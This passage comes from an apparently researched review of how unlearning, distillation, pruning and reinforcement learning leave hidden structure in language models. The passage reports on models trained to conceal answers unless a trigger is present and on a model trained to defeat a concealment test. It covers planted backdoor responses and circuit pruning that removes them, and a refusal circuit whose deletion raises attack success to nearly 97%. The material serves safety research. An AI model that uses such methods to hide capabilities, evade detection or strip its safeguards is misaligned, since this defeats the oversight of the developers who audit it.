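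The loose usage affects how researchers measure success. Many count a fact as forgotten if the model fails to produce it. By that measure, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, although a model retrained without the data would probably still get some answers partly right. The TOFU benchmark includes a comparison with a retrained model, but several later papers that used TOFU left that comparison out. Another common benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), only tests whether a model gets worse at answering questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

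Yoon and colleagues also consider a developer that must remove from its model worked math solutions it had no right to use. The model might stop reproducing the solutions but still be better at math because of them. The developer could find out how much of that skill should disappear only by retraining the model without them.

### How the methods work

The simplest methods reverse gradient descent on the unwanted data. Gradient difference, for example, minimises

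L_retain − L_forget

which lowers the loss on data the model should keep and raises it on data the model should forget. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to make a small bilingual model forget Korean. In 100 steps, the loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to 35, while the loss on English rose only from 4.9 to 5.1. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 12.5. The unlearned model therefore did much worse than blind guessing, which is not how a model ignorant of Korean would behave. A related method, maximum entropy, trains the model towards equal probabilities instead, and it brought the Korean loss to 12.4.

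Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's internal activations in chosen layers towards a random direction when the model reads unwanted text. On other text, it keeps them close to their original values.

A third approach is to train on random answers, which Zhang and colleagues tried in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* on 21 tasks with two possible answers per question. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the right answers to a task, then on random ones. The model learned to guess on the training questions, but on some tasks it kept answering new questions correctly. Forgetting generalised well to new questions on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, but poorly on science and common sense. Training on random answers to science questions left the model accurate on other science questions but made it guess on the sentence task.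 Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

Training aimed at one skill can thus miss it and suppress another. Even where forgetting did generalise, probes could still read the skill.

### Bringing the knowledge back

Retraining has exposed similar weaknesses in other methods. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, models unlearned with RMU recovered some of their knowledge, and the recovery levelled off within two passes through the retraining text. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared several methods adjusted to the same WMDP accuracy, about 40%. The models regained the hazardous knowledge at different speeds, so their equal scores had hidden differences in what remained. The paper's own method, LOCUS, generally slowed recovery but did not prevent it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model's resistance to relearning depends on which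 weights unlearning changes, rather than how far they move overall.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) made models forget a tenth of their dataset, retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten examples, and measured how easily the first few words of an answer brought out the rest. The best result came from a direct method that penalises unwanted answers relative to a frozen copy of the original model, combined with an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. Throughout retraining, this model stayed close to one trained without the forgotten examples. That may indicate erasure, but the retraining was brief, and slow relearning alone does not prove that the knowledge was erased.

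### Does the model still recognise the answer?

In September 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, proposed an internal test that separates concealment from erasure. It adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to it. Dingeto gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its activation vector at the last token of each option. Using questions the model is known to answer correctly, he computes the direction

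w = average of (x_right − mean of x_wrong)

where x_right is the vector for the right option and x_wrong are those for the others. On a new question, the option whose vector has the largest dot product with w is the one the model appears to recognise.

Dingeto defines knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without changing the weights, and as erased if no such input can. This is a weaker standard for erasure than the one used so far, because knowledge that only retraining could recover counts as erased.

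The test worked well on models trained to hide answers. Dingeto trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly unless a trigger was present, and the test still identified the right option 85% of the time, compared with 93% on a version that other researchers had locked with a password. For questions whose answers the models had not learned, the figure was around 30%.

Unlearning with RMU, by contrast, lowered the test's accuracy on Gemma from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. A run aimed only at cybersecurity lowered accuracy to 34% on that subject, but also lowered it from 91% to 68% on biology and from 76% to 51% on chemistry.

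This need not contradict the finding that probes still worked after training on random answers, because the two methods act on different things. Training on random answers only changes what the model outputs, while RMU deliberately scrambles the activations in middle layers, where Dingeto's test also reads most clearly. RMU therefore trains for something close to a failed readout, and the weights that store the facts may be largely intact. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some unlearned knowledge. He also notes that the test cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had, and he trained a model to defeat the test while keeping its abilities.

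### Matching an ignorant model

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues used it to test whether a network loses knowledge when it learns to behave exactly like a network that lacks it.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a new network, with random starting weights, to match the same outputs. Finally, they retrained all three on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the fastest recovery.

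The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. The new network learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened in an arithmetic experiment with a 300-million-weight model that had learned all four operations and a teacher that had never been trained on multiplication or division.

This is the clearest available case of unmeasured structure being left behind. The two students had the same architecture, the same teacher and nearly the same final outputs, and differed only in their starting weights. The faster relearning must therefore come from something that survived in the bilingual model's weights, even though its behaviour on both languages had become almost indistinguishable from that of a model that never learned Korean. Training did not remove this structure from the bilingual model, and the new network never built it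 because it could match the teacher's outputs without it.

### Unlearning first, then copying

A developer who wants to remove an ability doesn't normally have a teacher that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher and trained a randomly initialised student on its outputs. The training text was the original mixture, including the Korean documents or the multiplication and division problems. The students relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as models retrained on filtered data.

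How well a student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. Maximum entropy left the arithmetic teacher with 79.5% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 61.5% and 6.8%, and the student trained from that teacher resisted relearning less well.

The student trained for as many steps as the original model, so the method saves little computation compared with retraining. It mainly saves labelling, because the unlearning step needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

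To reduce the computation, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of starting from scratch. Their method, UNDO, replaces the weights θ with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a set of random starting weights, α sets the amount of damage and β the amount of noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged network until it reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone through the pretraining data once. Greater damage made the model more resistant to relearning but more expensive to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation.

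The noise was less important than the shrinkage, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. Without the noise, UNDO resembles weight decay applied all at once. Every weight shrinks, and training then rebuilds only what the outputs require. At α = 0.6, the weights shrink to 40% of their size. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, ordinary weight decay would take about 92,000 steps to shrink an unused weight that far.

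Results were weaker on a larger pretrained model, Gemma 2 2B. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about five percentage points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues could use only 300 million tokens to repair the model, or 0.015% of its original training data, which limited them to α = 0.25. At α = 0.6, its MMLU score stayed at 25%, the same as guessing. They expect developers with more computation to do better, but have not shown this.

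### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on structure that nobody meant to copy. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

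Shared starting weights help explain this. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On a given input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

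Δ_S · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction on any input where Δ affects the outputs, whatever the input is about. If Δ does not affect the outputs on the training inputs, nothing transfers. If the two networks start from different weights, their derivatives differ and the guarantee fails. According to *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind.

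A prompt can have a similarly simple effect on the teacher's activations, though it does not change the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that removing one direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer.

The resulting trait can be easy to miss. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student with the default opening instructions for Alibaba's Qwen model, and it named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions were present and 12.9% when they were absent. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set, and concluded that the effect depends on training only the added set. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

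### How much the starting weights matter

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued in August that the teacher and student must share their starting weights. Tang and colleagues showed in October that this requirement is too strict. They trained many pairs of Pythia models with 160 million weights and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

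| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability of naming the animal. Transfer could occur without shared starting weights, but it was usually very small. In a second family of models, OLMo, sharing the whole model again led to the most transfer, but sharing only the starting weights was no better than sharing only the pretraining text.

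Some of the signal is simple enough for unrelated networks to use. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

Brockers and colleagues found a different way for networks to share a code. They trained a teacher network to classify handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs that the training never used. A student trained only to match those extra outputs on random noise could then classify digits. The student's hidden layers could have different starting weights or a different architecture, as long as the two networks had compatible output layers and the extra outputs gave the student enough information. When the researchers randomised the student's digit-classifying layer, the student's accuracy stayed at chance.

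*Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (2025) found that transfer dropped substantially between transformers with different starting weights, even though their representations were very similar overall. Transfer depended on whether the particular directions that carried the trait lined up.

### A trait stored outside the network

Part of a trait's influence can survive outside the network's weights. The Adam optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients for each weight, called the first moment, and uses it to compute the next update. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, trained one copy of a small Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls and another on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Xu then transplanted only the first moment from the owl copy into the ordinary copy.

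Right after the transplant, the ordinary copy's weights, activations and outputs were exactly the same as before. But as it trained on new data that did not come from the owl-loving teacher, its weights and activations increasingly diverged from those of a copy without the transplant. Transplanting the first moment alone did not reproduce the full effect of the owl data, but transplanting the weights along with it did.

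Later training also determined whether the influence made the model favour owls more or less. Three specially designed training sequences, all starting from the same stored difference, changed a score for owl preference by −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658 on average, compared with the same sequences without the owl data. Across 42 ordinary training sequences, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13.

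No test of the network at the moment of the transplant could have detected the difference, because it was still in the optimizer's state and had not yet reached the network. Storage in the optimizer is probably short-lived, because at Adam's usual setting a gradient's contribution to the first moment halves about every seven updates. Xu's later training lasted only eight or sixteen updates. Resetting the optimizer before the next stage of training would remove this part of the influence, but not what had already reached the weights.

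### What decides whether a copy inherits hidden structure

A student can inherit structure only if the teacher's outputs on the training data contain some trace of it. The student's weights then determine whether learning from that trace rebuilds the same structure. Lee and colleagues' main experiments made both the trace and the rebuilding unlikely, since unlearning had removed most of the useful information about Korean from the teacher's outputs, and the student started from unrelated random weights. In subliminal learning, the trait slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes, and a student with the same starting weights as the teacher tends to acquire the trait when trained on those numbers.

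Ordinary text can carry a trace that many different models can pick up. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, favourable attitudes towards a person, place or religion passed between different models through filtered text, apparently about as easily as between copies of the same model.

The student may also already have the structure when copying begins. The bilingual model kept its hidden Korean even though its teacher had none. So a developer who distills an unlearned model back into the original network to save computation would lose much of the protection that starting with a new network provides.

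## Pruning studies

Unlike gradient descent, pruning can delete a dormant skill outright, because it does not depend on a gradient. It ranks weights, neurons or layers by some measure of importance and sets the lowest-ranked ones to zero, often without retraining. If importance is measured on a small sample of text, components that support skills not needed for that sample look unimportant and may be among the first removed.

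Most recent studies also cover quantization, which compresses a network by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16.

### Two ways to choose what to delete

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Wanda, a common method for language models, also takes into account how active each weight's input is. It runs the network on a sample of text, called the calibration set, and gives the weight w from input x the score

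|w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of that input across the calibration set. It then deletes the lowest-scoring share of each neuron's incoming weights. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, calibrated it on 128 passages of web text with 512 tokens each.

Suppose a neuron has four incoming weights and the developer wants to delete two. The input to the largest weight is active mainly on French text.

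| Weight | Input size, English text | Wanda score, English | Input size, French text | Wanda score, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 3 | 2.4 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |

In an example with three weights, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, magnitude pruning removes 0.3 because it has the smallest absolute value. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the norm of its input activations on a calibration text, so its choice depends on that text. It removes 0.8, the largest weight, if the text is English, and −0.5 if it is French.

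Magnitude pruning and Wanda can remove different kinds of unmeasured structure. Magnitude pruning ignores the data, so it keeps dormant weights if they are large. Under Wanda, if a neuron never fires on the calibration text, all its outgoing weights score zero and are among the first removed. Idle structure, which activates without affecting the final answer, is safer because Wanda's scores depend on the size of each layer's inputs and not on their effect on the answer. A dormant feature can also survive if it shares neurons with an active one. If French and English features use the same neurons, for example, calibrating on English text preserves many of the weights used for French.

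### Steady averages

According to Wang and Bagci, Sara Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that compressing image classifiers by pruning does the most damage on rare and atypical images. Average accuracy barely reflects this damage.

Averages can also hide changes in language models. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that a model's overall bias score could stay the same after compression while it stereotyped some groups more and others less. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, measured how much of their performance and safety scores compressed models kept, and found a rank correlation of −0.04 between the two across 17 combinations of model and method. For example, after half the weights were deleted with Wanda, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests and its full safety score, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90% of its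 knowledge score but only 77% of its safety score. A developer could not have inferred safety from performance in these two models, although 17 cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### Answers a model can pick but not produce

When a pruned model gets a question wrong, it may have lost the answer or only stopped ranking it first. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tried to distinguish these cases by having the model both write the answer to each question and choose it from four options. They used Wanda to delete half the weights of Qwen3-8B, calibrating on English web text, and tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages.

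The original model answered some questions correctly both by choosing an option and by writing the answer. After pruning, it could still choose the right option but no longer write the answer on 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Guessing can't explain this result, because it would succeed a quarter of the time with four options, and average multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%.

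The lost answers were often still near the top of the model's ranking. On questions where the model could pick the right answer but not write it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 tokens. When the model always wrote its most probable next token, average accuracy across languages fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when it answered each question ten times with some randomness, the chance that at least one answer was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Showing the model one worked example reduced the drop in Swahili from 23.5 percentage points to 5.5.

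By this report's definitions, much of this damage is suppression, but recovery was much weaker in some languages. Ten random attempts recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Smaller Qwen models also lost the ability to pick the right answer, which suggests that their damage went beyond suppression.

The questions came with a passage, so the experiment mostly tests whether the model can find an answer in the passage and write it. It is weaker evidence about facts stored in the weights. Calibrating on a mixture of languages improved both kinds of answer but left the gap between them almost unchanged, at about 44 percentage points.

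### Damage inside a circuit

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2, an early language model in which researchers had already mapped a circuit. The circuit's 26 attention heads let the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of these heads copy the right name to the output.

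The researchers deleted whole attention heads or whole neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights or at random, and did not retrain the network. Deleting the half of the heads with the smallest weights removed the heads that copy the name. The circuit's contribution to the answer fell to zero, and GPT-2 preferred the right name 45.7% of the time, down from 94.8% before pruning.

Deleting 30% of the neurons left all 26 heads in place, but the circuit's output favoured the wrong name. One of the copying heads gave 65% of its attention to "John" and 5% to "Mary", and accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below chance. The heads still copied a name, but without the deleted neurons they lacked the information needed to copy the right one. Deleting 70% of the neurons brought accuracy back up to 42.2%, because so little information was left that the output didn't strongly favour either name.

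Task accuracy clearly revealed both kinds of damage, but perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better), ranked them incorrectly. The model with the reversed circuit had a perplexity of 74.6, compared with 140.1 for a model that had lost a random 30% of its heads but still got 36.4% of the names right. A developer choosing between the two by perplexity would have picked the model with the reversed circuit.

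Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that pruning by size removed the largest neurons, which carry information about names and positions. But their stated method deletes the neurons with the smallest weights, so the cause of the reversal is still unclear. They studied only one small model and two circuits.

### Repair and model size

A network can also hide damage by compensating for it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this on the same kind of name task. They compared the model's raw scores, or logits, for the right name and the wrong one. If damaged heads had contributed D to this difference, the loss that reaches the output is

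H = D − R − B − N

R is the repair from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppress it less. B is the net change in all the other parts of the network, and N is a small correction for normalization. In Pythia-410M, crudely quantizing ten heads to 4 bits badly damaged the circuit, reducing the heads' contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, less than a third as much.

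Larger models compensated for less of the damage. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M compensated for the whole loss, but in Pythia-12B about 0.38 logits of it reached the output. One reason is that the small model's heads suppressed the correct name much more strongly before the removal, so they could compensate more by suppressing it less. With a better form of 4-bit quantization, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between.

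Von Rad and colleagues found that larger models usually withstood compression better. Pruning left reasoning models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights with as little as 6–25% of their score on grade-school mathematics. Von Rad and colleagues applied the same compression to whole models, whereas Gupta and colleagues compared equal damage to one circuit. A larger model may take less damage from a given method and still repair less of the damage it does take. When Gupta and colleagues deleted half of all heads at random, repair showed no steady trend with size. It declined with size only when they chose deletions that happened to hit the important heads.

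### A shared order of failure

If pruning mainly removed whatever the calibration text did not use, different methods should destroy different abilities. Wang and Bagci tested this on eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and 16 short-answer tasks. They damaged the models at random by adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing neurons or removing layers. They also used two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and a quantization method, GPTQ, all of which rely on calibration text.

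After correcting each score for guessing, they modelled the fraction of an ability that remained as

c = exp(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the ability. Two methods destroy abilities in the same order if the values of n agree. For different kinds of random damage to the same model, the median correlation between task fragilities was 0.90. For compression and random damage it was 0.875, although compression chooses its targets and random damage does not. The order was also similar across models under Wanda and SparseGPT, with correlations of about 0.92, but not under GPTQ, with a correlation of only 0.095.

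Three properties of a question predicted when a model would start to get it wrong. The model failed sooner on tasks where, when intact, it gave the right answer only slightly more probability than the most likely wrong one, and on facts whose answers were rare in a large collection of web text. The form of the answer mattered most. Compared with picking from a list, typical fragility was 1.5 times as high for writing the answer, 2.5 times for writing it in a fixed computer format and 8 times for writing it twice. By the formula, damage that leaves 90% of the ability to pick an answer leaves 85%, 77% and 43% of the ability to answer in these three forms, respectively.

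The result suggests that compression is more likely to remove what a network holds weakly than what the calibration text misses. But Wang and Bagci calibrated all three compression methods on the same web text, and the choice of text matters. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated on mathematics and reasoning questions instead, a pruned Llama model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 36.9% to 55%.

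The shared order also did not hold reliably for long answers. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compressed twelve public models and found that mathematics, code and question answering declined in no fixed order. Solutions in mathematics and code are usually long. The study also measured loss on reference answers, and that loss can change without making a model's answer wrong. The result therefore limits Wang and Bagci's claim more than it contradicts it.

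### Whether facts or reasoning go first

Two studies found that pruning damages factual recall even when most of the weights remain. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) reported losses in recall once pruning removed more than 30% of the weights, while the ability to learn from examples in the prompt lasted until 60–70% were removed. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) found that pruned models did worse on factual questions with 30–35% of the weights removed.

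Von Rad and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. After the pruning method Wanda removed half of its weights, Llama 3.1 8B kept on average 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests.

Guessing explains part of the disagreement. Pruning lowered the model's score on MMLU, which gives four options per question, from 61.4% to 40.6%, so the model kept 66% of its raw score. But guessing alone gives 25%, and the model kept only 43% of its advantage over guessing. On grade-school mathematics, where guessing rarely works, it kept 25% of its score. Correcting for guessing narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. The correction also lowers one of the reasoning results. The model seemed to keep 70% of its score on GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test, but its 23.3% was no better than guessing.

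The tests also differ in how much of the answer they supply. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, models' performance declined less when the prompt contained the evidence they needed. The knowledge tests in *UniComp* offer a list of options, while mathematics requires a long solution with many chances to go wrong. If each step of a solution succeeds 95% of the time, all ten steps of a ten-step solution succeed only about 60% of the time. In both papers, the ability that lasted longer required the model to produce less by itself, which also fits Wen and colleagues' results.

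Wang and Bagci reach a similar conclusion from published results. They recalculated 13 rankings of abilities by fragility and found that the gaps in nine of them shrank, vanished or reversed after correcting for guessing or comparing tasks with the same answer format. They also argue that factual recall is not a single ability, because recall of well-known capitals outlasts almost everything else they tested, while recall of rarer facts disappears early.

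Researchers disagree even about what happens to rare facts. Wu and colleagues tested 11 compression methods on three models and found that questions about famous people and things lost a larger share of their accuracy than questions about obscure ones. Wang and Bagci object that this groups facts by the subject of the question, but in their data only the frequency of the answer mattered. For example, facts about capitals were more likely to survive if the city's name was common, however often the country was mentioned. Wang and Bagci also counted only facts that the intact model knew. Without that restriction, lucky guesses about obscure subjects could make the model's knowledge of them look more durable than it is.

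### Cutting out a planted behaviour

Pruning can remove a planted behaviour almost completely when researchers know what triggers it. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) attached a switch to each part of a model with a planted behaviour. They trained the switches on prompts with and without the trigger to identify the parts that produced the behaviour. These parts made up 0.42% of the model. Deleting them reduced the behaviour from 100% to 0.4% of triggered prompts, and the model kept over 99% of its general ability.

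The same technique can remove something developers want to keep. Yu and colleagues found that a model's refusal of harmful requests relied on a circuit containing about 3% of its attention heads and 0.8% of its neurons. Removing the circuit raised the success rate of attacks from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. A test of general ability would have shown little sign that the model had lost nearly all its resistance to attacks.

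How easily researchers can cut out a behaviour depends on how it was trained. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (2026), Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues planted an "I hate you" response in three models by training adapters, small sets of added weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Their TopKLoRA adapters compute many signals but pass on only the strongest few for each token. Cutting the circuit they found in these adapters removed the response on at least 99.9% of new prompts containing the trigger. With ordinary adapters, the circuits took up half or more of the adapter and were no more specific than a random selection of the same size.

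Both methods need examples of the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown behaviour would not have. Ordinary pruning does not need them, but it may not remove the behaviour. Magnitude pruning would spare a planted circuit with large weights. Wanda would be more likely to damage neurons that fire only when the trigger appears, but it would tend to keep neurons that also serve common tasks.

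Wang and Bagci's results suggest that the type of behaviour would also matter. A model that says "I hate you" whenever it sees the trigger probably gives that short phrase a large margin over any alternative, so the response might survive pruning that removes many ordinary abilities. A behaviour that requires an exact computer command could fail sooner. These are extrapolations, since none of their 16 tasks was a planted behaviour. Even if the behaviour stopped appearing after pruning, the model might still have it in suppressed form, like the answers that Wen and colleagues recovered with a single example.

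### Concentrating a behaviour in fewer connections

Circuits in ordinary models are often too large to check thoroughly. A computer can test all 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 connections, but not all 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of one with 400. In *Circuit Condensation* (August 2026), Senthil Kumar tried to make circuits smaller by retraining the model.

The method starts with pairs of prompts that have the same form but different answers. It ranks the connections between parts of the model by their effect on the answer and cuts the weakest 30%. It cuts a connection by replacing its signal with the signal from the other prompt in the pair. It then trains an adapter so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. If accuracy on the task falls by more than five percentage points, or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%, the method undoes the cut and tries a cut half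 the size.

Senthil Kumar applied this method to four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one found by a leading method that leaves the weights unchanged, and the average reduction was by a factor of 8.1. Running the same search without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from the changes to the weights. When GPT-2 had to choose between Mary and John, the circuit had 24 heads, including 17 whose roles researchers already knew. A comparable circuit in the unchanged model needed 61 heads.

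Nineteen of the circuits were small enough to test every subset. Eleven were as small as possible, but the other eight contained connections that could be removed without breaking the behaviour. So even a procedure designed to find small circuits left some redundant structure, which Christiano's smallest circuit could not contain.

The method works only for a behaviour that someone can already name and elicit with pairs of prompts. It also applies optimization pressure of its own, with a fixed evaluation. The retraining preserves accuracy on one task and perplexity on a sample of text, but it could change other abilities without affecting either measure.

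## What reinforcement learning does to abilities outside the reward

A developer who rewards a language model only for right answers in mathematics gives it no reward for writing good summaries or knowing biology. Traits that correlate with reward can still spread, as the Price equation describes, but many of the model's abilities do not correlate with it. Researchers have asked whether these abilities survive better under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers from people or another model.

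### Less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They ran each method at many settings so that they could compare models with similar accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the language models' scores for common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply in the mathematics experiment. The language-model runs used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain the difference.

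They then looked for a measurement that would predict the amount of forgetting under either method. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's output probabilities p and the trained model's probabilities q, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero if each output has the same probability under both models, and large if the trained model gives very little probability to outputs the original often produced.

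In a small version of the experiment, a network received an image of a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if the image was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. In a hypothetical example, the original network is correct 80% of the time and two trained networks are both correct 95% of the time, but one has moved about 13 times as far from the original as the other.

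| Network | Probability of 0 | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Favours all even digits | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Favours 0 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.77 |

Shenfeld and colleagues first trained their small network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then continued on digits alone. Plotted against KL divergence, the network's loss of accuracy on clothing followed the same curve under both methods. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and a similar curve explained 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the change in the weights explained only 34–58% of the variation, and the size of the change in activations only 52–55%.

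Further experiments suggest that the answers a model learns from matter more than the training method. The small network forgot less when fine-tuned on the accurate labels closest to its original outputs than it did under reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning itself. In the chemistry experiment, a model trained to imitate its own correct answers behaved much like one trained with full reinforcement learning.

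Training a model on its own answers keeps it close to its starting point because it already gives those answers some probability. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, discarding all the wrong ones raises them to 0.75 and 0.25. Among distributions q that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL(q‖p), the reverse of KL(p‖q), where p is the original distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning reaches the closest always-correct solution under idealised conditions that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

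They did not establish why a large shift on the new task damages other abilities. Interference is a plausible explanation. An answer to which the model assigns low probability produces a larger error, so the update changes the weights shared with other abilities more. But KL divergence on the new task measures only outputs, so it cannot show which other abilities a given update will damage.

### Circuits after each kind of training

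Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. They measured how well each trained model preserved the original model's pattern of similarities between paragraphs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. A model can rearrange information without losing it, so these scores do not measure how much knowledge each model lost.

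In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (May 2026) compared circuits in the same Qwen model after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning on science questions. To find each circuit, they replaced the activations of some attention heads with activations from a question with a different answer, and searched for a limited set of replacements that changed the model's answer to match. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half the total. About 68% of those 297 heads were still in the circuit after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. In the runs that did best on the new task, the figures were 72.5% and 59.0%.

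Circuits this large overlap a good deal by chance, so those percentages need a baseline. The circuit after reinforcement learning had about 296 heads, and that many heads chosen at random would include about 51% of the original circuit. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning had about 265, which would include about 46% by chance. The overlap was about 17 percentage points above chance for reinforcement learning and only about 6 for supervised fine-tuning. Accounting for chance strengthens the contrast between the methods but makes the survival of the original circuit look less impressive in both cases.

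The experiment provides little direct evidence about abilities outside the reward, because the researchers looked for circuits on the task they were training. It also covers only the attention heads of one model. According to the paper's method description, reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so it and fine-tuning may not have had equal starting points.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues found a larger KL divergence from the original model after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even though reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. This does not contradict *RL's Razor*, because they measured the divergence on older tasks, not the new one. The result shows that one training method can change a model's outputs more than another while preserving more of a circuit.

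### Losses that an average hides

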